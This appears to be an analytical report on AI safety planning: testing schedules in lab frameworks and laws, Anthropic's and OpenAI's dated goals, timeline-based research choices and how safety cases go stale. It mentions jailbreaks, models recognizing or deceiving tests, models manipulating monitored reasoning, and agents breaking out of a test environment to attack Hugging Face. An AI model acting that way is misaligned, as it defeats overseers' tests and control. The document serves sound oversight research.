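OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also given up fixed testing schedules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests after each sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its uses. The 2025 versions of both frameworks replaced these numbers with looser rules. The change at all three labs is better evidence that precise schedules were hard to keep than Anthropic's late tests are. However, the labs may have copied one another, and all of them benefit from more freedom.

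Google DeepMind kept a useful part of the buffer idea. It sets alert thresholds meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. A lab that tests less often needs a wider margin between the alert threshold and the dangerous level, so it has to set the threshold lower.

Governments have added their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

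| Policy or law | Regular review | What requires action sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 version | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks (within 30 days) |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | No fixed number of months between tests | Plans to release a new frontier model; a major change in what an existing system can do |
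| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Regular tests, with no number of months | A model that may be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework every 12 months; report on the most capable models every 6 months, with exceptions | Reason to think that the framework, or the case for accepting a model's risks, no longer holds |
| California's SB 53 | Framework every year; summary of risks from internal use every 3 months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Release of a new or substantially changed frontier model; a critical safety incident (within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) |
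| New York's RAISE Act | Framework every year | A safety incident (within 72 hours) |

The yearly reviews in these laws cover a company's rules, while the shorter intervals mostly apply to its models. This difference makes sense because a rule such as "test before release" can stay the same for years, but a year-old test result may describe a model that is no longer in use.

The California law could encourage developers to make their testing schedules vague. A developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so one that promises tests every three months and finishes three days late risks a penalty that a developer promising only "regular" tests would avoid. A law that set a minimum testing frequency for everyone would remove that advantage, but the labs' experience suggests that any number lawmakers chose could soon be out of date.

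The EU Code goes furthest in asking companies to look ahead. Signatories must define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and the uncertainty in them.

Such a forecast can be useful even when it is wide. Suppose a company estimates a 10 percent chance of reaching the next tier within six months and a 50 percent chance within twelve, and its safeguards for that tier take nine months to install. If it starts now, the chance of reaching the tier before the safeguards are ready is between 10 and 50 percent. If it waits three months, the chance rises to 50 percent. A company that finds even the lower risk too high has to speed up the installation or be prepared to hold back the model.

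Regulators can also check these forecasts against what happens later, which they can do with few companies' private plans. But a company that predicts an early date may have to explain why its safeguards are not ready, so it may be reluctant to predict one, a common problem when a forecast is also treated as a target. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for the forecast before they discuss which safeguards the company needs.

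### Choosing a review interval

Anthropic's record supports a full assessment about every six months. Three months seems to have been too short for good tests in 2024, and in 2026 that interval would have left outsiders little time to review one report before the next. Twelve months would be too long, because at the recent pace the length of tasks models can complete grows eightfold in a year. A company could also release several generations of models in that time and then assess only the latest one.

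Six months is also too long to wait between assessments unless certain changes trigger earlier tests. A lab can run cheap automated tests every month and after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and save expensive work with outside experts for the full assessment. It should also analyze any significantly more capable model before using it widely, including inside the company. Anthropic's 30-day rule would be stronger if the period began when staff started using the model, because slow assessment would no longer delay the deadline.

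A lab should change its thresholds less often than it tests its models. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect, and three of them changed or clarified the threshold for automated research. In early December, Anthropic still listed the July version as current. Each change may have improved the definition, but anyone comparing the February and August reports has to work out whether a difference comes from the models or from the threshold. A lab could freeze its thresholds until after the next risk report, as factories freeze the near part of a schedule, while still allowing changes that make the thresholds stricter. This would let the lab correct a badly designed threshold, but not relax it when a model was about to cross it.

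No interval is short enough if the protections take too long to build. A lab needs

time between tests ≤ time to use up the buffer − lead time of the protections.

With a sixfold buffer, ninefold yearly growth and protections that take six months to build, the lab has to test at least every 3.8 months. If growth is twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, the buffer lasts only 4.9 months, less than the protections take to build. Even daily tests would give the warning too late, so the lab would have to start building the protections before the warning or hold back the model until they were ready.

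## Dated goals in the roadmaps of labs and safety organizations

A scaling policy can require a safeguard as soon as a model reaches some level of ability, but building that safeguard requires a schedule. Anthropic publishes one in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. OpenAI has announced dates for automating its own research. Safety organizations outside the labs have to choose research projects and hire people without knowing whether those dates are right.

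### Anthropic's record so far

Anthropic set its first roadmap goals on February 19, 2026. Many of them require departments with different managers to work together, and the company hopes a public date will encourage this. Anthropic's *Previous goals* archive keeps the original wording of goals it has finished or changed, so readers can compare what the company first planned with what it later counted as success.

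| Goal | Date set (2026) | First target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | February 19 | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished March 29 |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | February 19 | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished by April 2, with two projects |
| First phase of a study of extreme security | April 2 | May 15, 2026 | None given | Delayed to September 30, then finished |
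| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | April 2 | September 30, 2026 | None given | Finished September 30, then redefined more broadly |
| Policy proposals for governments | February 19 | July 1, 2026 | None given | Finished by July 8 |
| Keep Claude's training and behavior in line with its published principles | February 19 | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Redefined July 10, retired October 19 |
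| Automated red-teaming | February 19 | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Finished October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic reports that it finished six of these seven goals and retired one. Only three are recorded as finished on or before their first target date. Two more were logged one day and seven days after their targets, though the work may have been done earlier.

Some of the finished goals were easier than others. For the data-retention goal, Anthropic only had to write an internal report, which it did three days early. It had also promised to either set a new data-retention goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. On May 5 it announced that it wouldn't, because it was already working on a major data-retention project and didn't think another deadline would help. Outsiders can't tell from this whether Anthropic's handling of data has become safer.

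The red-teaming goal had a much better test. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders for finding ways around its classifiers, and in February it set out to build an internal method that could do at least as well as all of them combined. Anthropic later compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers, 24 comparisons in all. The automated system did better in 23 and tied in one, and it took a day or two, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

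Anthropic had chosen the comparison before it had any results, so this is the most convincing success in the table. But the original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, and the published comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic had also warned that progress on this research problem might be hard to predict. It finished almost three months early, so a planner can't assume that research always takes longer than expected.

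### Delayed, redefined and retired goals

In the delayed project, Anthropic studied what its work would be like under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the outside. The first phase was an inventory of the components it would need, with rough costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, the company postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on more general security improvements.

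Anthropic says it tries to avoid cases where it weakens goals "because we simply can't execute", and it presented this delay as a choice between priorities. That may well be true, but a team that has fallen behind can nearly always find something more important to do, so outsiders cannot tell a change of priorities from a failure to execute without knowing how much of the work was done. In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the project. It had built prototype environments and the inventory, but had done little on physical security.

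Anthropic redefined two goals. It renamed one of them from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it had decided that several methods could serve the same purpose. This change came after Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights, and it looks harmless.

The other change relaxed a deadline. Anthropic had planned to update Claude's constitution, the public statement of how its models should behave, within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it said, in what it called a clarification, that the 90 days would begin when it deployed a model trained on the new version. If it changed the text on January 1 and deployed the model on June 1, the deadline for publishing the new version would be August 30 instead of April 1.

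In October, Anthropic retired the whole goal of upholding the constitution. Parts of the work had gone well, and Anthropic now tests agreement with the constitution in every model it assesses. But it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely running a new check on samples of its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

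Dropping a check that finds nothing can be sensible, but the check may have been too weak to find anything. Anthropic could test this by planting bad examples in the data and counting how many the check catches. With the goal retired, the October roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, one of its four main subjects. The company says it is still considering which goals would be most effective.

### The goals that are still open

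On October 19, Anthropic listed five open goals.

| Open goal | Date set (2026) | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators inside labs | October | December 15, 2026 |
| Automated investigations of attacks that misuse Claude | February | January 1, 2027 |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for threats | February | January 1, 2027 |
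| Policy options for controlling the pace of AI development | October | January 15, 2027 |
| A strong majority of a long list of security improvements | February | July 1, 2027 |

Anthropic would miss the goal on the pace of AI development only if it published neither a proposal nor an explanation of why it decided against one. The security goal is far more demanding, and in October the company added two areas to it, including the physical security of data centers. But "strong majority" is imprecise. If the list had 40 items, completing either 27 or 36 might qualify. Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link, and an attacker needs only one of the items the company leaves undone.

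The dates also fit badly with the company's own forecast. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals before its systems can automate the work of large research teams. It thinks that could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027, but its largest security goal is not due until July. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, which gives it more reason to bring that date forward or to say which of the improvements it needs first.

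Parts of the roadmap have not been updated along with the rest. In October, its description of current risks was still dated February and rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage as very low, although Anthropic's August risk report had raised the rating for misaligned models to "low".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reviews the first version and describes the company's new approach as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He doubts that even the ambitious goals are ambitious enough. In his view, the measures Anthropic lists for automated research deal mainly with misuse, theft and bad behavior already present in a model, and do little about the danger that AI would improve too quickly for anyone to control.

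The record is too short to show whether Anthropic's confidence is well calibrated. Anthropic met both of its high-confidence goals, to within a day. If its chance of meeting each such goal were 60 percent, it would still meet both 36 percent of the time. Numerical probabilities would make the record more useful as it grows, because it is unclear how often a "moderate confidence" goal should succeed.

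Anthropic also grades itself. Outside researchers have examined parts of its risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, drew on nonpublic documents. A similar review of the roadmap could check whether changed priorities or trouble with the work caused a delay.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals for automating the company's research: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman warned in his post that the company "may totally fail at this goal". Kellogg (2025) preserves the text of the post in *automated research*.

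The dates soon served as both targets and forecasts, which can bias the forecasts. Altman had called the September date "plausible" during a livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information treated remarks by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as a specific prediction of what the company expected.

Altman's post did not define "intern." By March 2026, Pachocki was describing it as a system that could do tasks that would take a person a few days, The Decoder reported. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, offered a more informal test. He told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

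OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal on September 6, 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether the system runs on hundreds of thousands of chips.

Most of its evidence is about how much researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though the company also had more computing power than before.

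These figures measure effort, so an agent that works all night on a bad idea still adds more than a day to the total. Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it is unclear whether the extra hours bring equal gains in scientific output. OpenAI similarly says that research as a whole probably won't speed up in proportion to these numbers.

Success rates are closer to what the goal requires. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks. Excluding cases with uncertain outcomes, it found that success generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. The goal includes longer tasks that would take several days.

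Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in November agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving the systems that run finished models.

None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows human direction. METR's tests also support the claim to some extent, since they put GPT-6 Astra's task length at about 40 hours. Whether the goal was met depends on how often an intern may fail and how much help it may need, and OpenAI did not set figures for either in advance. OpenAI could have set a stricter test by naming 100 research tasks in October 2025 and asking outsiders to grade the results a year later.

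A goal with a date is easier to check than one without, even if the goal is loosely defined. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* forecast that systems would "soon" be able to do tasks that take a person days or weeks, but "soon" doesn't set a date after which the forecast would be wrong.

### What an 11-month goal and a 29-month goal can tell a planner

OpenAI announced its research intern goal 11 months before the target date and its automated researcher goal 29 months before. A lab setting an 11-month goal may already be building the model that will meet it, and can move staff and chips to the project if progress is slow. OpenAI's September date for the intern therefore reflected both what it already had and where it had decided to direct its effort.

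The later date depends much more on the pace of progress. If one forecast assumes that task length doubles every four months and another assumes every seven, they differ by a factor of a little over two after 11 months and almost nine after 29.

One success is weak evidence that OpenAI is good at setting dates. Suppose an observer thinks the company is equally likely to be a good planner, which meets 80 percent of its goals, or a poor one, which meets 40 percent. After one success, the observer should put the chance that it is a good planner at 67 percent. If a poor planner could meet 70 percent of its goals by defining their terms later, the same success would raise the chance only to 53 percent.

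The definition of the March 2028 goal has also varied. The Decoder described a system of many agents that could independently tackle complex problems in fields including mathematics and physics. *Built for broad benefit*, an OpenAI plan from June 2026, says only that by that date AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. By August, agents were already doing 76 percent of the work measured by working time, or 3.1 of every 4.1 days. OpenAI could plausibly say it has already met this weaker version of the goal, though the version The Decoder described might be years away.

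Safety decisions could also move the date. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. OpenAI had already slowed down once, in July, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

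Such restrictions may delay a goal by less than they appear to. In August, OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra, and the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. The researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, so total use hardly changed. A lab can therefore slow work on its most dangerous model while its other research continues.

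If OpenAI misses the March 2028 date, outsiders will want to know whether the technology fell short or the company chose to delay. OpenAI could make this clear by publishing separate dates for when it expects to be able to build the system and when it expects to have the safeguards to use it.

How useful either date is depends on how long the planner needs to prepare. A team that needed nine months to build monitoring for automated interns had to start by December 2025, so the 11-month goal gave it just enough warning. The same team could wait until June 2027 to start preparing for the automated researcher, and would know much more by then. A team that needed 18 months to prepare for the automated researcher had to start by September 2026. The distant goal is most useful to planners with long projects, who have to act on it while it is still very uncertain.

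A goal could be reached before its target date. Anthropic considers comparable automation plausible about a year before March 2028. A safety team that would be in trouble if the earlier date proved right needs a plan for that date, even if it thinks the later one is more likely.

### Planning for short timelines

In AI safety, a "timeline" is the time someone expects to pass before AI reaches a certain capability, such as automating AI research. Timelines of a few years are called short, and those of a decade or more are called long. The difference matters to safety organizations because testing current models may take months, while training a new researcher can take several years.

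Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organization Apollo Research, argued in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) that the work is urgent because it has to be ready before it is needed. He thought it plausible that AI could replace a lab's top researchers by 2027 and complained that nobody had published a detailed plan for that case. The essay prioritizes measures labs could adopt quickly, such as better security, closer monitoring of models and keeping the models' written reasoning readable.

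If there is a 20 percent chance each year that AI research becomes automated, a one-year project has an 80 percent chance of finishing before then, and a five-year project has a 33 percent chance. If unfinished work is worthless, the longer project must be about 2.4 times as valuable to be the better choice.

But unfinished work may have some value. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that AIs could take over incomplete research projects, and that the people who started those projects can point the AIs toward them. If an unfinished project keeps half its value, the five-year project has to be only about 1.4 times as valuable.

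Nesov's argument holds only if labs spend computing power on those projects and people can trust the results. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher could also do alignment research, but says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace with other progress. An organization that leaves a project for AI to finish should at least write down how to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Work that can be done quickly can also soon become outdated. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing", partly because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning. Kahn adds that models can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any reasoning down. Monitoring reasoning was one of the measures on Hobbhahn's list only 20 months earlier. It was probably still worth pursuing because it helped in the meantime, but an organization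 that had trained all its staff in it alone would now have a problem.

Another argument for planning around short timelines is that each additional person working on safety makes a bigger difference if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will be working on it by then. By this argument, an organization that sees a 30 percent chance of short timelines should still plan around them if its work would do more than 2.3 times as much good in that case (0.7 ÷ 0.3).

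It is hard to know whether the true figure is above or below 2.3. A small field leaves easier problems unsolved, but it also has less time to solve them and less power to get its solutions adopted. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organization Redwood Research, imagines a lab in a hurry, where about ten employees work on preventing an AI takeover and can use only measures that need few resources and don't annoy their colleagues. Each of the ten might make an enormous difference, but an additional person working outside the lab might make none unless the ten had the time and permission to use that person's findings.

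There is better evidence that people can influence rules while few exist, as Anthropic did with the first scaling policy. But this influence lasts, so it is a reason to work on rules early whichever timeline is right.

Some advocates of urgency add that an organization can switch to slower work later if AI takes longer than expected, but cannot recover lost time if AI arrives early. This is true of work that can wait, but less true of training people or running a five-year study, which would end three years later if it started in 2030 instead of 2027. An organization that repeatedly says only two years remain may also find it harder to keep its staff and donors.

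Short timelines can lead an organization to policy work rather than quick technical projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on the theory of alignment for many years, but concluded in early 2024 that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time and moved its main effort to policy and public communication. Its 2025 agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favors building the ability to halt AI development internationally. The institute is trying to delay the arrival date, which the usual comparison treats as fixed.

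### Planning for long timelines

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people can direct their efforts better when a danger is close, because they know more about it. Work that changes the direction of a field, builds skills or brings in more people is better done earlier, since its effects need time to grow.

Suppose a senior researcher can either do research or spend two years training two new researchers who become equally productive. Over ten years, doing research yields ten years of work, while training yields 24 (three people working for eight years). The two options yield the same amount of work if only three years remain, or four if the new researchers are half as productive.

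The calculation assumes that the skills remain useful, but AI agents are already taking over part of what junior researchers do. Brown's preference for a model over a human intern should worry organizations that hire people mainly to write routine code. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced in August, so choosing research questions may be a safer skill to learn. Agents could take on more of that planning before a student who starts a doctorate now finishes it.

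Slow technical research depends on a similar assumption, that discoveries about today's systems or about AI in general will apply to much later systems. General theories may be more likely to apply than studies of a particular model. But a theorist who works for ten years without testing an idea on a real system may learn very late that it doesn't apply.

### Dividing resources between the two

An organization that is unsure about timelines can support both kinds of work. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million in funding for technical safety research. It listed 21 areas, ranging from tests of how models misbehave today to theoretical work on what training teaches them.

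Funding a mixture of short-timeline and slow work makes sense if the best projects of each kind get money first, so that later grants do less good. Suppose a grantmaker has $10 million, and the benefit of each kind of work grows with the square root of the money spent on it. Short-timeline work is useful only if timelines are short, and slow work only if they are long. For the same spending, short-timeline work does three times as much good when timelines are short as slow work does when they are long.

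| Chance of short timelines | Best grant to quick work | Best grant to slow work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3.6 million | $6.4 million |
| 30% | $6.2 million | $3.8 million |
| 35% | $7.2 million | $2.8 million |

If later grants did as much good as earlier ones, the whole $10 million would go to slow work at a forecast of 20 percent and to quick work at 30 percent. A grantmaker using that rule would have to reverse its program whenever forecasters changed their minds, as several did between 2025 and 2026. With diminishing returns, a change from 20 to 30 percent moves only $2.6 million from slow work to quick work.

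A small organization doesn't need to copy this division internally, because ten researchers split between two subjects may do neither well. The balance matters across the field as a whole, so a group that is good at slow research can reasonably specialize in it, especially if most others have turned to urgent work.

Organizations can also look for work that is useful at any time, as Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They considered it plausible that very powerful AI would arrive by 2030, and concentrated on measures that developers could quickly add to current training methods if they had to. This approach may neglect measures that would require a different way of building AI.

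Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw Anthropic's 2026 policy as a sign that the company believed it had to put its safety plans into "triage mode", because ways of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) relays his comments from an interview with TIME. In planning, triage can mean dropping projects that look too slow.

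Anthropic's study of extreme security shows why keeping a small version of such a project can be worthwhile. When the company delayed the study in May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It moved most of the effort to general security but did not cancel the study. By October, it had identified which systems would take longest to change and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future".

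## How long a safety case stays valid

A safety case can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Safety cases come from industries whose products change slowly. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique by specialists in safety engineering and law. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, but they replace their best models every few months.

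### How a safety case goes out of date

Suppose a lab sells a model as a coding assistant. In its safety case, the lab claims that the model cannot plan a cyberattack on its own, that filters block dangerous requests, and that the model has no harmful goals.

The lab can undermine this case by adding to the model's abilities through further training or better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it check its work). Customers can also undermine it by finding new uses. If a power company connects the assistant to its control systems, a coding mistake that would once have crashed a website could cut off electricity.

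Attackers also improve. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's protections. An expert may need months to find one, but once someone posts it online, thousands of people can copy it in an afternoon.

The tests can also stop measuring what they used to. In February 2026, Anthropic said it hoped to develop new ways of assessing automated research, especially as the existing methods stopped distinguishing between models. By August, its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. This problem is easy to miss because the tests still produce results that look as reassuring as before.

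Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case during design and revise it until they retire the system. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. AI developers more often argue that a model is safe because they tested the finished version and found nothing wrong.

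When a lab replaces a model, its tests of the old one provide little evidence about the new one, but evidence about how the lab screens training data or supervises its models may still apply. The comparison with engines is limited because engineers know why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, while AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behavior. Evidence about development may therefore be weaker support for a safety case, even though it stays valid longer.

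### Inability, safeguards and dispositions

A lab making an argument from inability claims that its model could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer must show that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. The sketch includes one buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolding, and another for additional training that uses more than 10 percent of the computing power of pretraining. Once improvements exceed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case.

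The first buffer allows for a fixed amount of improvement, so how long it lasts depends on how fast improvement happens. If prompts and scaffolding improve twice as fast as expected, a buffer meant to last a year will last six months. A new model can use up the whole buffer as soon as it becomes available.

A finding that a model lacks a capability can quickly lose its value. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research in important fields. By November, the company expected progress fast enough to meet its threshold, so the February finding was badly out of date as a measure of how close Anthropic was to automating research.

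In an argument from safeguards, the lab accepts that the model could help someone cause harm but claims that its protections keep the risk low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer worried about novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer pays a red team to get past the safeguards and records how long this takes. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many novices would put in that much effort and how likely they would be to succeed. The red team keeps testing after release, using new jailbreaks from social media and black markets.

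The developer in this example only has to look one month ahead. It claims that it can correct a problem within a month of noticing that the risk is rising toward the limit, and that the risk will stay below the limit for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. The second claim is plausible if a serious attack takes weeks to prepare, because most attackers would not finish before the correction.

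Clymer and colleagues chose one month as an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's reaction time. A developer that needs three months to fix a problem would have to limit the risk three months ahead. The safety case works like a rolling plan whose horizon is at least as long as a repair takes.

A promise to fix faults within a month of finding them does not help until the developer finds them. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers. The safeguards argument therefore depends on how well the developer looks for faults as well as how fast it repairs them.

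An argument from dispositions is a lab's claim that a model would not try to cause harm even if it had the chance. Anthropic made this argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6 in its February report. It cited its experience with earlier models and its tests of the new model's behavior. It also argued that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate those tests.

The claim about deception is itself partly an argument from inability, because Anthropic supported it by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and limited skill at long software projects. By November, METR's estimated time horizon for the best public model was more than three times as long as for Opus 4.6. An argument about a model's dispositions can therefore weaken as models become more capable, even if their goals are as harmless as before.

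Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has harmful goals. If a harmful model would pass the lab's tests only one time in 25, and a harmless one would always pass, a pass reduces the chance to 1 percent. If the harmful model can recognize the tests and passes half the time, a pass reduces the chance only to 11 percent, which is much weaker support for the safety case.

| Argument | What can end it | How long it is likely to last |
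|---|---|---|
| Inability | A stronger model, better tools or prompts, tests that every model passes | Until the next much stronger model, or less if the present one is near a threshold |
| Safeguards | A new jailbreak, a faulty filter, a stronger model behind the same filter | Weeks, unless the lab keeps testing and repairing |
| Dispositions | New training, or a model that can recognize or deceive the tests | Until the lab retrains the model, but no time at all if it can already deceive testers |

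These durations are rough judgments, because labs have been writing such cases for only a few years. As models improve, labs will probably have to give up the argument from inability first and rely on arguments that need more upkeep. Anthropic was partway through this change in February. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not give enough help to people trying to make novel biological or chemical weapons, but for known weapons it relied on classifiers and other safeguards.

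### Dynamic safety cases

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Carmen Carlan and colleagues proposed a five-step system for keeping a safety case up to date. They adapted it from methods for self-driving cars, whose makers also change the software after release.

1. The developer writes the safety case in a form that software can read, with each claim linked to the evidence and the other claims that support it.
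2. It attaches measurements to the claims and sets a limit for each. For the claim that a model cannot plan a cyberattack, the measurement might be its success rate on a set of hacking tasks, with a limit of 10 percent.
3. Software checks the measurements and looks for changes to the model or to the documents that the case cites.
4. If a measurement passes its limit, the software marks the claim as doubtful, along with every claim that depends on it.
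5. People investigate, then repair the argument, add protections or restrict the model. The developer decides in advance which warnings must go to senior managers or a regulator.

In planning terms, the measurements are triggers. The links between claims should save work, because if a new jailbreak affects four claims out of 60, the developer can leave the other 56 alone. *Safety cases for frontier AI* mentions the same benefit for ordinary safety cases, which make it easier to see how a change in the evidence affects the whole argument.

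The software can only check what somebody decided to measure. If the original argument left out a danger, all the measurements can stay within their limits while the danger grows. Carlan and colleagues accept that the original argument still has to be right, especially for severe risks.

False alarms are another difficulty. If a developer monitors 50 independent measurements, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any week, there will be at least one false alarm in about 40 percent of weeks. Staff may start to ignore alarms. Looser limits would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

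Carlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for a cyberattack safety case, not on a model in use. Clymer and colleagues have since worked out how one part could operate, using continued red-teaming to update a risk estimate. They provide an online calculator that readers can try, but the developer in their example is hypothetical. Anthropic regularly updates its risk reports, but its staff write them as long documents. No lab appears to have published a safety case that software updates in the way Carlan and colleagues describe, and nobody seems to have tested whether this would reveal problems sooner.

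Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and wants developers to focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's worry seems strongest when a case comes up for renewal, because the model is already earning money by then, which gives its developer an incentive to conclude that the old argument still holds.

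### Why nuclear plants can wait ten years

In many countries, the operator of a nuclear plant has to review its whole safety case about every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2013 guide to these reviews lists 14 subjects, including the condition of the equipment, the effects of aging, outside hazards such as floods, and how the operator manages its staff. The operator compares the plant with current safety standards as well as those that applied when it opened. A review can take up to three years.

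Ten years between full safety reviews suits a reactor because its basic design stays the same. Steel and cables deteriorate at measurable rates, and the plant does the same job throughout its life. Over a decade, small modifications accumulate, experienced staff retire, and researchers learn more about earthquakes and aging metal. Together these changes justify reviewing the whole plant again, but they usually happen slowly enough that the review can wait until then.

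The ten-year review of a nuclear plant is also a backstop, because some events trigger a safety assessment sooner. An operator has to assess the safety of an important modification before making it, and regulators inspect plants continuously. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the European Union had its plants tested against extreme events without waiting for their next scheduled reviews. The United States doesn't require ten-year reviews and relies on continuous oversight and license renewal.

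If an AI lab copied the nuclear interval, it would not review a model's safety case until long after it had retired the model. The comparison works better for a model that stays fixed. If a hospital used a model to summarize patients' notes and never retrained it or gave it new tools, the model's safety case might stay valid for years. The hospital would still have to watch for new attacks and for doctors using the summaries in ways the case did not cover.

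### Planning around assumptions

Military and water planners have developed methods for plans that may fail before their next review. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army in the late 1980s. The planner first identifies the plan's load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would require a significant change to the plan. The planner then asks which of them are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the plan's horizon.

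For each vulnerable assumption, the planner chooses a signpost, which is an event or measurement that would show the assumption was starting to fail. The planner also looks for shaping actions, which make failure less likely, and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails. The coding assistant's safety case could use all three.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
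|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot plan a cyberattack alone | It completes half of an easier set of hacking tasks | Remove hacking material from its training data | Build stronger filters now |
| Filters stop novices | A red team gets through in under a week | Pay outsiders to report jailbreaks | Prepare to limit access within a day |
| Customers use the model only to write code | Requests to control machinery appear | Forbid such uses in the contract | Write a safety case for industrial use |

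An organization can do all this without predicting when an assumption will fail. But Dewar's method depends on people noticing their own assumptions, and the ones everyone in a company shares are the hardest to notice. The energy forecasters of the 1970s could have listed dozens of assumptions without thinking to question whether energy use would keep rising with the economy.

Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues presented a related method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using water management in the Netherlands as an example. Planners identify the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, then estimate when those conditions might arrive. If a dike protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimeters, its "sell-by date" is 50 years away if the sea rises 10 millimeters a year, and 100 years away at 5 millimeters a year. The planners then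 map the measures that could follow, such as raising the dike or moving houses, and mark which early choices would rule out later ones.

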